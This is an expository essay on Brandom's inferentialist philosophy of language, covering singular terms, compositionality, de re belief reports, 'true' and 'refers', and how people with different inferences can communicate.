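Brandom's test for singular terms, which include names and phrases such as "Anna's cat", is whether inferences that substitute one for another always work in both directions. Anyone who may infer "Samuel Clemens wrote *Tom Sawyer*" from "Mark Twain wrote *Tom Sawyer*" may also make the reverse inference. Substituting one predicate for another can give an inference that works in only one direction. For example, "This is red" implies "This is coloured", but not the reverse. If the test works, an inferentialist can identify the words that stand for objects without using the notion of standing for something.

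In *Brandom's Burdens*, Fodor and Lepore give what look like simple counterexamples. Magdalen is a college of Oxford University, so "Father was at Magdalen" implies "Father was at Oxford", but not the other way round. Likewise, if John painted his whole arm red, he painted his wrist red, but he could have painted only his wrist.

Brandom replies that they have left out a quantifier. He denies only that one name can be stronger than another in every sentence, and "Father has never set foot in Oxford" implies "Father has never set foot in Magdalen", which reverses the direction. He also argues that any language with negation must have terms that behave in this way, and for this pair of names we can see why in three steps:

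1. Suppose that, whatever we say of Magdalen, we may infer the same of Oxford.
2. Then "Father was not at Magdalen" implies "Father was not at Oxford".
3. So if Father was at Oxford, he was at Magdalen.

The same reasoning applies to any other sentence about the two places, so if the inference held in one direction for every such sentence, it would also have to hold in the other.

Negation also reverses inferences between predicates. "Felix walks" implies "Felix moves", but "Felix does not move" implies "Felix does not walk". Brandom replies that this does not cause the same trouble, because "does not walk" is a predicate in its own right. If we hold "walks" and "moves" fixed and change only the name, the inference always goes from walking to moving. We can negate what we say of Felix, but the name "Felix" has no negative that would reverse the inference.

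This settles the cases of Magdalen and the painted arm. Fodor and Lepore's objection to the method's starting point is harder to answer. The test compares names across whole predicates, so we must be able to distinguish the name from the rest of the sentence before we can apply the test.

### Building the roles

Substitution does not settle every inference. In Brandom's example, that an apple is red does not follow from its being ripe, or from its being a Macintosh, but does follow from the two together. He agrees with Fodor and Lepore that the roles of the parts do not determine the role of the whole. He thinks this is a fact about languages, not a fault of inferentialism in particular, and warns us "not to treat languages as more compositional than they are". Substitution gives us a place to start with a new sentence, and we may have to look at apples to learn what else follows from it.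 This fits his view that people can be committed to more than they know. But someone who reads "There is a ripe Macintosh in the trombone" seems to understand it completely before finding out what colour the apple is.

McCullagh had already argued in 2003 that an inferentialist can make inferential roles compositional. He distinguishes two demands we might make of a theory of meaning. The first is that we can state it in a finite number of clauses, since otherwise it is hard to see how anyone could learn the language. The second is that every clause concerns a single word. An inferentialist can meet the first demand by adding a clause for "brown cow", since people store only finitely many beliefs like the farmer's and so the theory will need only finitely many such clauses.

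McCullagh also shows how to meet the second. We give "brown" a role that allows the inference to "dangerous" only in sentences where "brown" occurs together with "is a cow". He defends this restriction by pointing out that nearly every inference has restrictions. "John's suit is brown" implies "John's suit is coloured", but "Nothing in Gerald's room is brown" does not imply "Nothing in Gerald's room is coloured". Speakers who have the words "if" and "and" do not need the restricted role, because they can say that if something is brown and a cow, it is dangerous.

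We could just as well give the special role to "cow" and leave "brown" alone. McCullagh accepts this, since either theory would let a person interpret the farmer correctly, just as two manuals can both teach someone to use a toaster. His reply meets the objection as Fodor and Lepore stated it, but it also makes the objection look less important than they supposed. If we can make any inference compositional by writing it into a word, then compositionality in this sense is little evidence either way about whether roles are meanings.

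Hlobil and Brandom's implication frames lead to a similar result without the arbitrary choice. In these frames, the contexts that make up a sentence's role can contain other premises. The role of "Bertha is brown" as a premise therefore includes the context in which "Bertha is a cow" is another premise and "Bertha is dangerous" is the conclusion. The role of "Bertha is a cow" includes the matching context with "Bertha is brown" as the other premise, so nobody has to assign the inference to danger to just one of the words "brown" and "cow".

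The *Handout for Lecture 3 Roles and Reasons* gives rules for computing the roles of logically complex sentences from those of their parts. Using "p and q" as a premise has the same effect as using both p and q as premises. "p and q" is a good conclusion in a context if p is a good conclusion there, q is a good conclusion there, and the two together are good as alternative conclusions. In ordinary logic the third condition would be redundant, because adding an alternative conclusion never makes a good inference bad.

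We can apply this to the frame about one cat, which had 16 contexts and two sentences, "It has four legs" and "It has lost a leg". The two sentences are absurd together as premises whatever else we add, so their conjunction is good as a premise in all 16 contexts. As a conclusion, "It has four legs" failed in the two contexts where the only premise was that the cat had lost a leg. "It has lost a leg" failed in four others, where the lost leg was not a premise. The two sentences never fail as alternative conclusions. The conjunction therefore fails as a conclusion in six contexts and is good in the other ten.

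This semantics is compositional because we compute the role of the whole from the roles of its parts, and holistic because each of those roles covers the entire language. An account can therefore count all inferences toward meaning and still build meanings from parts. The semantics is less helpful about learning. The roles of "Bertha is brown" and "Bertha is a cow" settle what follows from both sentences together because we wrote every combination into them at the start, and a child who has just learned "brown" and "cow" has not done that. The rules do compute something new for sentences with "and", "if" and "not", but they apply to whole sentences, and an inferentialist still needs to extend them to names and predicates. *First-Order Implication-Space Semantics* (2026) takes up that task, and mentions that Jaroslav Peregrin used a version of the method in 2025 to argue that inferential roles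 are compositional.

*Compositionality, communication, and commitments* (Drobňák 2024) gives an account closer to how people understand sentences as they hear them. It represents a word's meaning as a set of inferential rules. One may infer from "X is a lion" that X is an animal, was born and has a mane, and from "X is a book" that X is made of paper and is for reading. A hearer combines these rules to work out what follows from a whole sentence. If a visitor tells a zookeeper that the lion is eating a book, the zookeeper can conclude that an animal is eating paper and that she should stop it.

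Drobňák's approach also handles phrases that cause trouble for the simple representational account. A stone lion is not a lion, so "stone lion" does not refer to things that are in both the set of stone things and the set of lions. On his view, "stone" blocks some of the inference rules for "lion", such as the one leading to "animal", but leaves others, such as the one leading to "has a mane". Representationalists can add similar structure to their word meanings, and many linguists do. Drobňák argues that representationalists have no use for this structure once they know which things a phrase applies to, whereas inferentialists need it to work out what the speaker is committed to.

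His rules include some inferences that are not analytic, such as from "lion" to "has a mane" (lionesses have none) and from "book" to "made of paper" (some books are not), but they do not include every good inference. He postpones the question of how to decide which rules belong to a word.

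## How does an inferentialist explain talk about things in the world?

Substitution can show what "John" contributes to the sentences it occurs in, but it leaves open whom the name refers to. A representationalist would look for a relation between the name and the man, perhaps a causal one. Brandom looks at how people say what somebody is talking about. In English they mostly do this with "of" and "about", as in "Her remark was about the cat". He thinks that describing how people use these words, without relying on the notion of representation, would explain what representation is.

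According to Brandom, "of" and "about" get their representational sense from their place in reports of what people say, believe or want, so he sets out to explain those reports. Other uses of the words, such as the "of" in "the pen of my aunt" and the "about" in "weighing about five pounds", have nothing to do with representation.

### Two ways to report a belief

In 1956 Quine published a story about a man, whom we can call John, who has several times seen a stranger in a brown hat behaving suspiciously and concludes that the stranger is a spy. John also knows a grey-haired pillar of the community named Ortcutt, whom he once saw at the beach and does not suspect of anything. John does not know that the stranger is Ortcutt.

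The sentence "John believes Ortcutt is a spy" has two readings:

- De dicto, or "about what is said": John believes *that* Ortcutt is a spy. This is false, because John would deny the sentence "Ortcutt is a spy".
- De re, or "about the thing": John believes *of* Ortcutt that he is a spy. This is true, because the man John suspects is Ortcutt.

Quine saw that the readings differ in which substitutions they allow. Replacing "Ortcutt" after "of" with any other expression for the same man keeps a true report true. After "that", the replacement may make a true report false. For example, John believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy, but he may not believe that Ortcutt is a spy, even though they are the same man.

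Representationalists can say that the de re report relates John to Ortcutt himself, whatever anyone calls him. Fodor and Lepore point out in *Brandom's Burdens* that inferentialists do not seem entitled to the notion of reference that this explanation relies on. Brandom therefore needs another explanation of why the two reports differ.

### Who answers for which words

Someone who keeps score attributes commitments to other people and undertakes commitments of her own. Without the word "believes", she could show that she attributed a commitment to John only by how she treated him, for example by challenging him. With it, she can state that she does, much as "if" lets people state an inference that they previously only drew. Her report is itself a claim, so in making it she attributes one commitment to John and undertakes another, to the report.

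Brandom's rule for de re reports uses only these materials. Suppose that, on Helen's score, John acknowledges the claim "The man in the brown hat is a spy". Helen may then say that John believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy. If she herself also accepts that the man in the brown hat is Ortcutt, she may say that John believes of Ortcutt that he is a spy, whether or not John would accept that identity. Paul, who thinks the man in the hat is Smith, will report the same belief differently:

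| Reporter | Who the reporter thinks the man in the hat is | De dicto report | De re report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helen | Ortcutt | John believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy | John believes of Ortcutt that he is a spy |
| Paul | Smith | John believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy | John believes of Smith that he is a spy |

Helen and Paul agree about what John would say but disagree about who was wearing the hat. The word "of" marks the part of the report for which the reporter, not John, is responsible. The rule is stated only in terms of what people accept, including identities, and doesn't use the notion of reference. Someone who accepts an identity is committed to substituting one term for the other.

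Brandom illustrates the point with a sly prosecutor, who says that the defence attorney believes a pathological liar is a trustworthy witness. The attorney protests that he believes the man who just testified is trustworthy. The prosecutor answers that he has given everyone good reason to think this man is a pathological liar. To be fair, the prosecutor should have said that the attorney claims *of* a pathological liar that he is a trustworthy witness. That wording shows that "pathological liar" is the prosecutor's own description.

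Scare quotes do the reverse. When a politician says that the patriotic freedom fighters liberated the village, her opponent may reply, 'Those "patriotic freedom fighters" massacred the entire population.' The opponent takes responsibility for the claim but leaves the politician responsible for the description. Brandom thinks scare quotes are as important philosophically as de re reports, though he admits that few philosophers seem to agree, judging by how much they have written on each.

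On this account, John has one kind of belief, which can be reported in two ways. Brandom supports this by observing that people can put one report inside another. Helen can say that Paul believes of Ortcutt that John believes of him that he is a spy. If every new form of report required a new kind of belief, there would be infinitely many kinds of belief.

The two styles also have different uses. Suppose that Nicole intends to shoot a deer and mistakes a cow for one. To explain why she pulls the trigger, we should report de dicto that she believes there is a deer in front of her. To predict what will happen, we need the de re report that she believes of a cow that it is a deer, since she is likely to end up shooting a cow. De re reports are less useful for predicting what John will try to do. He believes of Ortcutt that he is a spy, because of the hat, and that he is not a spy, because of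 the beach. John is not being irrational, but we could not tell from these two reports whether he will call the police the next time he sees Ortcutt.

The shortest spy is a harder case for Brandom's rule. Nearly everyone who thinks there are spies, and that no two of them are equally short, believes that the shortest spy is a spy. If Helen knows that Ortcutt is the shortest spy, the rule lets her say that these people believe of Ortcutt that he is a spy, even if they have never heard of him and have no information about him that would interest the police. David Kaplan and others concluded that a proper de re belief requires some special connection with its object, such as having seen it. Brandom calls reports of beliefs that meet this requirement "epistemically strong" and explains them separately. He thinks they were a detour for understanding aboutness in general. But many representationalists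 consider the special connection the main topic, because they think seeing Ortcutt is what allows John to have thoughts about him at all.

### Picking up someone else's words

The rule also relies on the word "he" in "John believes of Ortcutt that he is a spy". This is a case of anaphora, in which the interpretation of one expression depends on an earlier one. A representationalist would say that "he" refers to whatever "Ortcutt" refers to. In *Making It Explicit*, Brandom says instead that "he" inherits the substitution commitments of the earlier expression. Suppose Helen says, "A man phoned this morning. He wants his umbrella back." If the man who phoned was the plumber, she is committed to the claim that the plumber wants his umbrella back. Paul can reply "He can have it" without knowing who phoned, because his "he" inherits its commitments from Helen's.

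Brandom argues that even pointing depends on anaphora. Suppose Helen points and says "That is a cat", then points again and says "That is asleep". We can conclude that some cat is asleep only if she pointed at the same thing both times, and repeating "that" does not ensure this, since she may have pointed at a dog the second time. If she says "That is a cat, and it is asleep", the conclusion does follow, because "it" inherits its commitments from "that". A use of "that" would be useless for reasoning if no later word could pick it up in this way.

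If this is right, even the words that seem most directly attached to things would have no use in reasoning without other words that refer back to them. But it does not follow that anaphora explains what "that" stood for, which presumably depended partly on the cat and Helen's finger.

### "True" and "refers"

When Ruth says "The swatch is scarlet" and Carl answers "That's true", he claims what she claimed without repeating her words. In 1975 Dorothy Grover, Joseph Camp and Nuel Belnap called expressions like "That's true" prosentences, because they stand in for sentences as pronouns stand in for names. In Brandom's adaptation of the idea, "is true" turns an expression that picks out somebody's claim into a prosentence, so anyone who says "What Ruth said is true" is committed to whatever Ruth said.

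People need the word "true", or some other device for the same purpose, to endorse a set of claims without listing them. "Everything Ruth told you is true" commits the speaker to all of Ruth's claims, including any the speaker has not heard.

Brandom's inferentialism also changes the traditional account of knowledge as justified true belief. Suppose Carl credits Ruth with knowing that the swatch is scarlet. He attributes to her a commitment, which corresponds to belief, and an entitlement, which corresponds to justification. For truth, he accepts the claim himself rather than attributing anything more to Ruth or to her claim. Brandom thinks that philosophers who look for the property of truth mistake this endorsement for a special sort of description.

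"True of" combines the treatment of "true" with the rule for "of". Henry Adams thought that Benjamin Franklin had only popularised the lightning rod. If Adams was wrong, he believed of the inventor of the lightning rod that this man did not invent it, but that does not mean he believed a contradiction. Anyone who thinks that Franklin invented both bifocals and the lightning rod can conclude that "invented bifocals" is true of the inventor of the lightning rod.

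Brandom treats "refers" in much the same way. Suppose Paul keeps calling somebody "the Colonel", and Helen, who doubts that the man was ever in the army, says, "The person Paul refers to as 'the Colonel' has left." Her phrase works like a pronoun that picks up Paul's words. It lets her talk about the man without agreeing that he is a colonel or needing a theory of how Paul's words came to be attached to him. On this account, "'Felix' refers to Felix" amounts to saying that the one people call "Felix" is Felix. It does not describe a relation between a word and a cat that could explain what the word means.

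### Descriptions the reporter would reject

Fodor and Lepore grant that Brandom may have described some of what people do in making these reports, but they deny that he has explained what a de re report means. Suppose someone says, "Bill believes the present king of France is bored," and France does have a king who, unknown to the reporter, also owns a bakery in Lyon. If the report is true de re, then Bill also believes of the owner of the bakery that he is bored, even if the reporter rejects that description of the king. So the truth of a de re report cannot depend on which descriptions the reporter is prepared to answer for.

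They expect Brandom to reply that the right descriptions are the ones the reporter *should* accept. Then, they say, a reporter misuses the language whenever she rejects a correct description, and only God could avoid this, because nobody else knows every true identity. They conclude that no such norm can exist.

Brandom has a good answer to this, since he distinguishes the commitments people acknowledge from those they undertake without realising it. Suppose a man believes that Kant revered Hamann and that Hamann was the Magus of the North. He is committed to the claim that Kant revered the Magus of the North, even if the question has never occurred to him, and he misuses no words by failing to draw the conclusion. Similarly, the reporter is committed to more than she knows by her claim about the king and Bill. The rule describes what she does in making the report, while what follows from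 the report depends on which identities hold.

The answer also covers mistaken reporters. Paul's willingness to answer for the name "Smith" does not make it true that John has a belief about Smith, and Helen, who thinks the man in the hat was Ortcutt, will say Paul's report is wrong. Fodor and Lepore raise a similar worry about beliefs concerning Vulcan, who does not exist. People who do not believe in Vulcan can reject any report that someone has a belief of him, however sincere the report.

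But the answer depends on which identities really hold, not on which ones people accept. For Brandom, to call an identity true is to endorse it, and Helen and Paul endorse different ones, so he still has to explain what makes one of them right.

### Correct and taken to be correct

Helen distinguishes between what Paul thinks follows from John's remark and what really follows from it. To work out the second, she uses her own beliefs as extra premises, because she takes them to be true. Paul makes the same distinction about her, using his own beliefs. One might object that the correct consequences are those that follow with the help of true premises, whoever accepts them. Brandom agrees, "Just so; that is what each interlocutor wants to say".

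Brandom's argument for objectivity in *Making It Explicit* starts from the idea that no one's score is official. He extends this to the community, and criticises theories on which whatever a community agrees on is correct. All speakers share the distinction between what is correct and what someone takes to be correct, although they disagree about which claims fall on each side. In *Inferentialism and Some of Its Challenges*, he puts this in terms of concepts. A de dicto report gives a person's conception of copper, for example, through the inferences she is disposed to draw, while a de re report gives the concept, through the inferences that are in fact correct. Each speaker assumes that the same correct inferences bind everybody.

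Cristina Lafont objected in 2002 that a difference between two people's views is not the difference between being right and being thought to be right. When Helen and Paul disagree about the hat, we know so far only that they disagree. Other critics say the argument proves at most that speakers share norms. People who use each other's claims as premises have to treat themselves as bound by common rules, but a whole community can share rules and still be wrong about the world.

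The last chapter of *Articulating Reasons* gives another argument, which does not depend on comparing perspectives. The claims "The swatch is red" and "We are all entitled to claim that the swatch is red" would rule out different things even if people were always in a position to assert both or neither. If there had never been any people, nobody would have been entitled to claim anything, but the swatch (or at least a red piece of rock) could still have been red. For Brandom, what a claim rules out is part of its content, so a claim about the swatch is not a claim about anybody's entitlement, and agreement among all of us does not settle whether it is true.

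This is a better argument, but it requires "There have never been any people" to be compatible with "The swatch is red". Brandom defines incompatibility in terms of entitlement, and it is hard to see how anyone could be entitled to claim that there have never been any people. Fodor and Lepore's example of a coin that lands heads, with no evidence about how it landed, raises the same difficulty. The intuition behind the argument seems right, but Brandom's definition may not support it.

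In later work, Brandom says that people who find that they have incompatible commitments must do something to repair them, and this duty could also strengthen the argument about perspectives. When Europeans all agreed that swans are white, none of them could correct the others by appeal to a different opinion. Then travellers reported black swans in Australia, and people who trusted the reports could not keep all their commitments. A whole community can thus discover a mistake by its own standards. The argument assumes that nobody's claims are exempt from challenge, though some communities have held that a pope or a king cannot err on certain matters. It also relies heavily on observation. The travellers said "black" because a black bird was in front of them, and a representationalist will suspect that the objectivity came from the bird.

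### How much representation is left?

Chalmers thinks that Brandom rejects representational content, and puts him among the inferentialists who do not try to explain truth conditions. But in *A Social Route from Reasoning to Representing*, Brandom writes that the contents of sentences "stand in inferential relations, and they have truth conditions".

Brandom can grant this because his inferentialism is expressive, not reductive. He claims only that, starting from inference, we can work out what it is for words to be about things. Similarly, every closed figure with three straight sides has three angles, but someone can specify the figure by its sides alone and then work out that it has angles. A reductive inferentialist is like someone who thinks there could be three-sided figures without angles, to which we might add the angles later.

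Chalmers still has a reason for his classification, because he wants to know how a state of mind connects to the world, and Brandom explains "true" and "refers" without describing any such connection. *A deflationist theory of intentionality?* (2008) interprets Brandom's analysis of de re reports by analogy with deflationist theories of truth, on which the word "true" is useful but there is no substantial property of truth for philosophers to investigate. On this reading, Brandom treats talk of what our thoughts are about in a similar way.

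The shuffled animals show that the deflationist reading leaves out what determines which animal a word refers to. When Helen says that Paul believes of Felix that he is hungry, she connects Paul's words with hers. If "Felix" names the dog Rex for both of them, and we shuffle their other words to match, all their reports will be as good as before, and "'Felix' refers to Felix" will still be true. So de re reports explain how people coordinate what they are talking about, but they do not determine which animal it is. Brandom has to explain that with the other part of his theory, on which a word's role includes seeing things and acting on them. A representationalist can accept nearly everything Brandom says about "of" and still think that the main question is how perception ties words to animals.

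Rorty makes the opposite complaint, that Brandom keeps too much. In *Robert Brandom on Social Practices and Representations*, Rorty (1998) admires how Brandom explains our knowledge of objects with almost no reference to experience, a word that does not appear in the index of his 700-page book. Rorty thinks this makes William James's and Dewey's talk of experience obsolete. But Brandom still uses "fact" and "represent", and Rorty thinks this concedes too much, because people who hear that facts make our claims true are likely to imagine sentence-shaped things in the world for our sentences to match.

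Brandom argues in *Vocabularies of Pragmatism* that talk of facts making claims true is harmless once we see how people use it. Someone who says "John's remark is true because it is a fact that there are photons" means that we may infer the truth of his remark from the existence of photons, not that the fact acts on the remark to make it true. Carl can hold Ruth's claim to the facts, but he does so by comparing it with the facts as he takes them to be, so he is comparing what she accepts with what he accepts.

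Brandom also spells out his argument that there were truths about photons before there were people, which depends on moving "true" past the past tense:

1. Before there were people, there were photons.
2. So before there were people, it was the case that there are photons.
3. So it is true that, before there were people, it was the case that there are photons.
4. So before there were people, it was true that there are photons.

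"True" changes places with "not" and "possibly" in the same way as in the step from 3 to 4, so that step isn't the trick it looks like. For example, "It is true that it is not raining" is equivalent to "It is not true that it is raining". To reject the conclusion, Rorty would have to deny what physicists say about photons or change how the word "true" works. Brandom also uses a joke he credits to Abraham Lincoln. If we agreed to call a tail a leg, a horse would still have four legs, because changing how we use words can't give it another.

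Brandom does not expect to persuade Rorty, who may think it foolish to try to tame dangerous expressions like "correspondence to the facts", because "they are always liable to reassert their wild nature". Rorty is probably right that many philosophers will hear that phrase as an explanation of truth, whatever Brandom means by it. But readers can also make the opposite mistake, as Chalmers did when he read an attempt to explain representation as a refusal to believe in it.

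## If no two people draw the same inferences, how do they understand each other?

Brandom needs the notion of talking about the same thing partly to explain how people understand each other. On his view, every good inference counts towards a word's meaning, and what a person infers from a sentence depends on what else she believes. Since no two people have the same beliefs, no two people seem to mean the same thing by anything they say. In *Communication*, a chapter of his book on Brandom, Wanderer thinks this challenge is particularly strong for Brandom because he openly accepts the features of inferentialism that cause it and avoids most of the solutions other philosophers have suggested.

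Ernest Rutherford believed that electrons orbit the nucleus of an atom. Physicists no longer think that electrons have definite positions and orbits, so we would naturally say that they disagree with him. Brandom points out that they could not disagree with him if his other beliefs gave "electron" a different meaning. Their denial would not contradict his claim, just as "Banks have no vaults", said of rivers, does not contradict a claim about places that keep money. Israel Scheffler and Paul Feyerabend had noticed this difficulty in the 1960s. It threatens the idea that science makes progress, because later physicists would have started talking about something else instead of correcting what Rutherford said about electrons.

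The same difficulty affects one speaker at different times. In 1911 Rutherford concluded from experiments that an atom has a concentrated charge at its centre. If all his inferences with "atom" fixed its meaning, he did not change his mind about atoms, because the claim he accepted was not the one he had doubted. His reasoning also looks faulty, since its premises would use "atom" in the old sense and its conclusion would use it in a new one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) lists both problems, and adds that two people could mean the same by their words only if they shared all their beliefs, in which case they would have nothing to tell each other. Mueller, in *Löst Brandoms Inferentialismus bedeutungsholistische Kommunikationsprobleme?*, explains that Brandom does not want to play down the differences in what people know, because he thinks they are the point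 of communication.

### Talking about the same thing

Quine accepted that meanings differ from theory to theory but held that people can still refer to the same things. Brandom's example is a Zoroastrian who worships the sun and says "The seventh god has risen." An astronomer draws very different conclusions from talk of gods, but she can take "the seventh god" to stand for the sun and conclude that the sun has risen. Similarly, a modern physicist can contradict Rutherford because both are talking about electrons.

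Brandom adopts this answer, but he cannot simply assume reference. He explains it through the substitutions that speakers endorse and through reports such as "He believes of the sun that it has risen". Although he appeals to reference to explain communication, he still needs inferential roles because, on his account, they explain how words come to refer to anything.

Whiting (2008), in *Meaning Holism and De Re Ascription*, objects that the astronomer must already understand the Zoroastrian to choose the right substitution. The astronomer replaces "the seventh god" with "the sun" because she knows what he is talking about. She may know this from something else he says, for instance that the seventh god is the bright thing that rises in the east. But "bright" and "rises" also have different roles for the two of them, so she would have to interpret those words first, and so on without end.

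This isn't decisive, because the astronomer doesn't have to be sure of a substitution before she makes it. She can guess that "the seventh god" stands for the sun, and keep the guess as long as it makes sense of what he says and does. If he uses the words at dawn and never at midnight, she has some support for the guess. She doesn't need to understand him already to do this, but she does need a way to compare his words with hers.

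Whiting also considers whether pronouns could avoid the regress. Beryl says "Jones lied in court" and a friend answers "He sounds untrustworthy." The friend's "he" refers to whoever Beryl's "Jones" refers to, even if the friend knows nothing else about Jones. Whiting grants that the friend does not have to work out a substitution, but objects that the friend still does not know which other expressions Beryl would exchange for "Jones", and so does not know what she is saying. This seems to ask too much. People often gossip about strangers, and we would ordinarily say that the friend understood Beryl. But the friend must also understand "lied" and "court", and pronouns do not explain how.

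Shared reference is also not enough for understanding. Someone who takes "The morning star is the evening star" to mean only that Venus is Venus has the reference right but misses that the body seen in the morning is the same one seen in the evening.

### Matching sounds and responses

Perhaps people understand each other when their words have similar, though not identical, inferential roles. Rutherford and a modern physicist both infer from "This is an electron" that the thing has a negative charge, is far lighter than a proton and creates a magnetic field when it moves. Fodor objects that if they mean different things by "electron", they also mean different things by "charge", "proton" and "magnetic field", so we have not yet found anything they share. Whiting attributes a more general version of this objection to Fodor and Lepore. Two people understand a word similarly if they accept enough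 of the same inferences, but inferences are the same only if they contain the same concepts. Similarity would then presuppose the shared concepts it was supposed to replace.

Brandom answers that the two physicists at least share the sounds. Like us, Rutherford is committed to applying the sound "electron" when he sees lightning, and to applying "charge" and "magnetic field" when he applies "electron". He and we also avoid touching a bare piece of metal after saying that a strong flow of electrons is passing through it. So we can compare how he and we use the sound before we decide what either of us means.

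Brandom takes from Davidson the idea that to interpret someone is to pair that person's sentences with one's own. Ideally the pairing is a homomorphism, which means that it preserves structure. If Rutherford treats one sentence as following from another, our counterpart of the first should follow from our counterpart of the second. Pairing his "electron" with our "electron" preserves the inferences to negative charge, small mass and the magnetic field, but not the inference to orbits. Pairing it with "muon", our name for a heavier particle with the same charge, would preserve the inferences to the charge and the magnetic field, but a muon has about a ninth of the mass of a proton, so the inference to small mass would also be doubtful. "Electron" is the better match, but it is still imperfect, so we understand Rutherford only partly.

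Brandom's answer depends on being able to describe sounds and behaviour without mentioning meaning. Empiricists wanted a neutral base for comparing vocabularies with the world, while these descriptions seem to let us compare vocabularies with each other. They are not neutral in Rorty's strict sense, since "lightning" and "metal" belong to the describer's own vocabulary. But to compare two uses of "electron" we only need a description that does not depend on either. Rutherford could have agreed with us about when there was lightning, just as the Jesuit mathematicians confirmed what Galileo had seen near Jupiter. An interpreter may not even need the other person's agreement. The astronomer wants to match the Zoroastrian's words with her own, so she can describe the dawn in her own way when she records what he says at that time of day.

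Such a description may not be enough. Several pairings can preserve structure equally well, as when we swap "red" and "green" in a language with no other colour words. Brandom can exclude that swap by including people's responses to blood and grass. A greater difficulty is that he describes more than sounds and movements. He says that Rutherford is *committed* to applying "electron" when he sees lightning, which is more than saying that he usually does, since people also make habitual mistakes. The interpreter must also tell whether Rutherford is inferring one claim from another or merely making one sound after another. She could check whether he takes back the first claim when someone refutes the second, but then she is already treating him as someone who reasons. Brandom can accept this, because his theory includes commitments from the start, but it means that his account does not derive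 meanings from behaviour alone.

Similarity between people's inferences also explains understanding better than it explains contradiction. Understanding plausibly comes in degrees, but a physicist who denies that electrons have orbits seems to contradict what Rutherford said, not just something similar to it. To explain that contradiction, Brandom still needs the claim that they are both talking about electrons.

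### Sophie's car

Brandom thinks the communication problem depends on a picture he traces to John Locke, in which a speaker communicates an idea if her words produce the same idea in the hearer's head. Brandom proposes instead that understanding a remark means being able to work out what it commits the speaker to, given her beliefs, and what it would commit the hearer to, given his own, and to move between the two.

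Whiting's example can show how this works. Sophie says "The car is parked in the garage." Suppose that her neighbour Leo believes that the car ran over a cat and that someone stole a bicycle from the garage. Sophie knows neither of these things and thinks the garage is safe. What follows from her remark depends on which of these beliefs we add to it:

| Background belief | Who has it | What follows when we add it to Sophie's remark |
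|---|---|---|
| The garage is a safe place | Sophie | The car is in a safe place |
| The car is the vehicle that ran over the cat | Leo | The vehicle that ran over the cat is in the garage |
| The garage is where someone stole the bicycle | Leo | The car is where someone stole the bicycle |

Leo can use Sophie's belief to predict that she will not go out at night to check on the car, and his own beliefs to decide where to look for a dented bumper. If he considered only his own conclusions, he would expect Sophie to be worried already. He would learn nothing about the cat from her remark if he considered only hers. Because he can consider both, he also knows what to tell her if he wants her to move the car.

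Brandom compares speakers who draw different inferences to Fred Astaire and Ginger Rogers, who dance a single dance although he steps forward when she steps back. Soldiers marching in step share something simpler, because they all make the same movements.

Gábor Forrai, in an essay in Merker (2009), *Verstehen nach Heidegger und Brandom*, describes more exactly what such speakers might share. On his reading of Brandom, they share a function, or rule, that takes a person's background beliefs and gives the commitments and entitlements that a claim brings with it. Suppose Romeo has met mostly happy bachelors and Juliet mostly miserable ones. When someone tells them that Jim is a bachelor, Romeo concludes that Jim is happy and Juliet concludes that he is miserable. They can still agree on this much:

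- Given that most bachelors are happy, "Jim is a bachelor" entitles a person to "Jim is happy".
- Given that most bachelors are miserable, it entitles a person to "Jim is miserable".

Each can predict the other's conclusion by applying the rule to the other's beliefs. Both know the rule as part of knowing the language, so neither conveys it to the other in conversation. The rule does not help if the hearer rejects the speaker's description. Someone who admires the prime minister and hears "That scumbag has called a press conference" has to work out whom the speaker means before learning anything from the remark.

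Forrai's reading makes the communication problem look smaller. People who believe different things will draw different conclusions even if they agree completely about what follows from what. In the small language about one cat, someone who believes the cat has four legs and someone who believes it has lost one can accept the same list of good implications. Sophie and Leo are probably in this position.

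Rutherford and a modern physicist probably do not associate the same function with the word "electron", because they seem to disagree about what follows from something's being an electron. According to Forrai, Brandom says that physicists of Rutherford's time did not associate the same function with the word as physicists do now. We could insist that they did, and that they differed only in a background belief, such as that every particle follows a definite path. But we could describe any other difference in the same way. We would then have to decide which differences belong to the function and which to the beliefs we apply it to. That is very close to the distinction between meaning and belief that Brandom, following Quine, hoped to do without.

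Forrai also argues that Brandom can't avoid privileging some inferences. Suppose a woman walking along a railway finds the front part of a snake on one side of the track and the back part on the other. She infers that a train has cut it in two. She is using "snake" and "train" in their usual senses, but the inference is too unusual to fit any pattern her community has established. If the rules that give words their meaning come from what people hold one another to, as Brandom thinks, they cannot include every good inference. Following the woman's reasoning takes general intelligence as well as knowledge of the language. Forrai thinks Brandom's account of understanding can survive this, because the privileged inferences need not be sharply separated from the rest, and members of a community may disagree about which inferences are privileged.

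### Dancing alongside each other

Whiting argues that Brandom's account fails even if we accept his picture of communication. Leo may describe the car as the vehicle that ran over the cat and report that Sophie claims of it that it is parked in the garage. But the part of the report that Sophie is supposed to accept still contains the words "parked" and "garage", which have different roles for her than for him. She would not infer from "That is the garage" that someone stole a bicycle there. If Leo moves these words out of that part as well, nothing follows the final "that", and his sentence is hardly grammatical and does not report a claim. We might take the final "that" to point at the car's being in the garage, but then Leo could report only claims he agreed with, since he can't point at a situation that he thinks does not exist.

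Whiting concludes that Brandom's speakers each attach their own significance to what the others say, and that they are dancing "alongside each other but not with each other".

The words of Leo's report do not have the same role for him as Sophie's remark has for her. Brandom would agree, since this is why he asks Leo to keep track of two sets of consequences. But Leo does not seem indifferent to Sophie's attitudes. He records what she takes to follow from her remark, uses it to predict what she will do, and tells her about the bicycle because he can see that she does not know. Whiting has a stronger point about the words in which Leo keeps his record. When Leo notes that Sophie thinks the car is safe, he uses his own word "safe" and has to suppose that it matches hers closely enough. He can therefore move between their perspectives only as well as he can match their words.

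Whiting also complains that the only reason Brandom gives for rejecting the commonsense picture is that it conflicts with his own theory. *A Puzzle about Communication* (2021) offers a reason that does not depend on any particular theory of content. It starts from Kripke's story of Peter, who has heard of a pianist called Paderewski and a politician called Paderewski and does not realise that they are the same man. Suppose a friend who knows they are the same man tells Peter that Paderewski is in town. Peter could take the news to be about the pianist or the politician, and these are two different thoughts for him. The friend has only one thought, which cannot be identical to both, and there is no more reason to identify it with one than with the other. From several variations on Kripke's story, the paper concludes that communication cannot be the transfer of a thought from speaker to hearer.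 This supports Brandom's criticism of Locke, though not his alternative.

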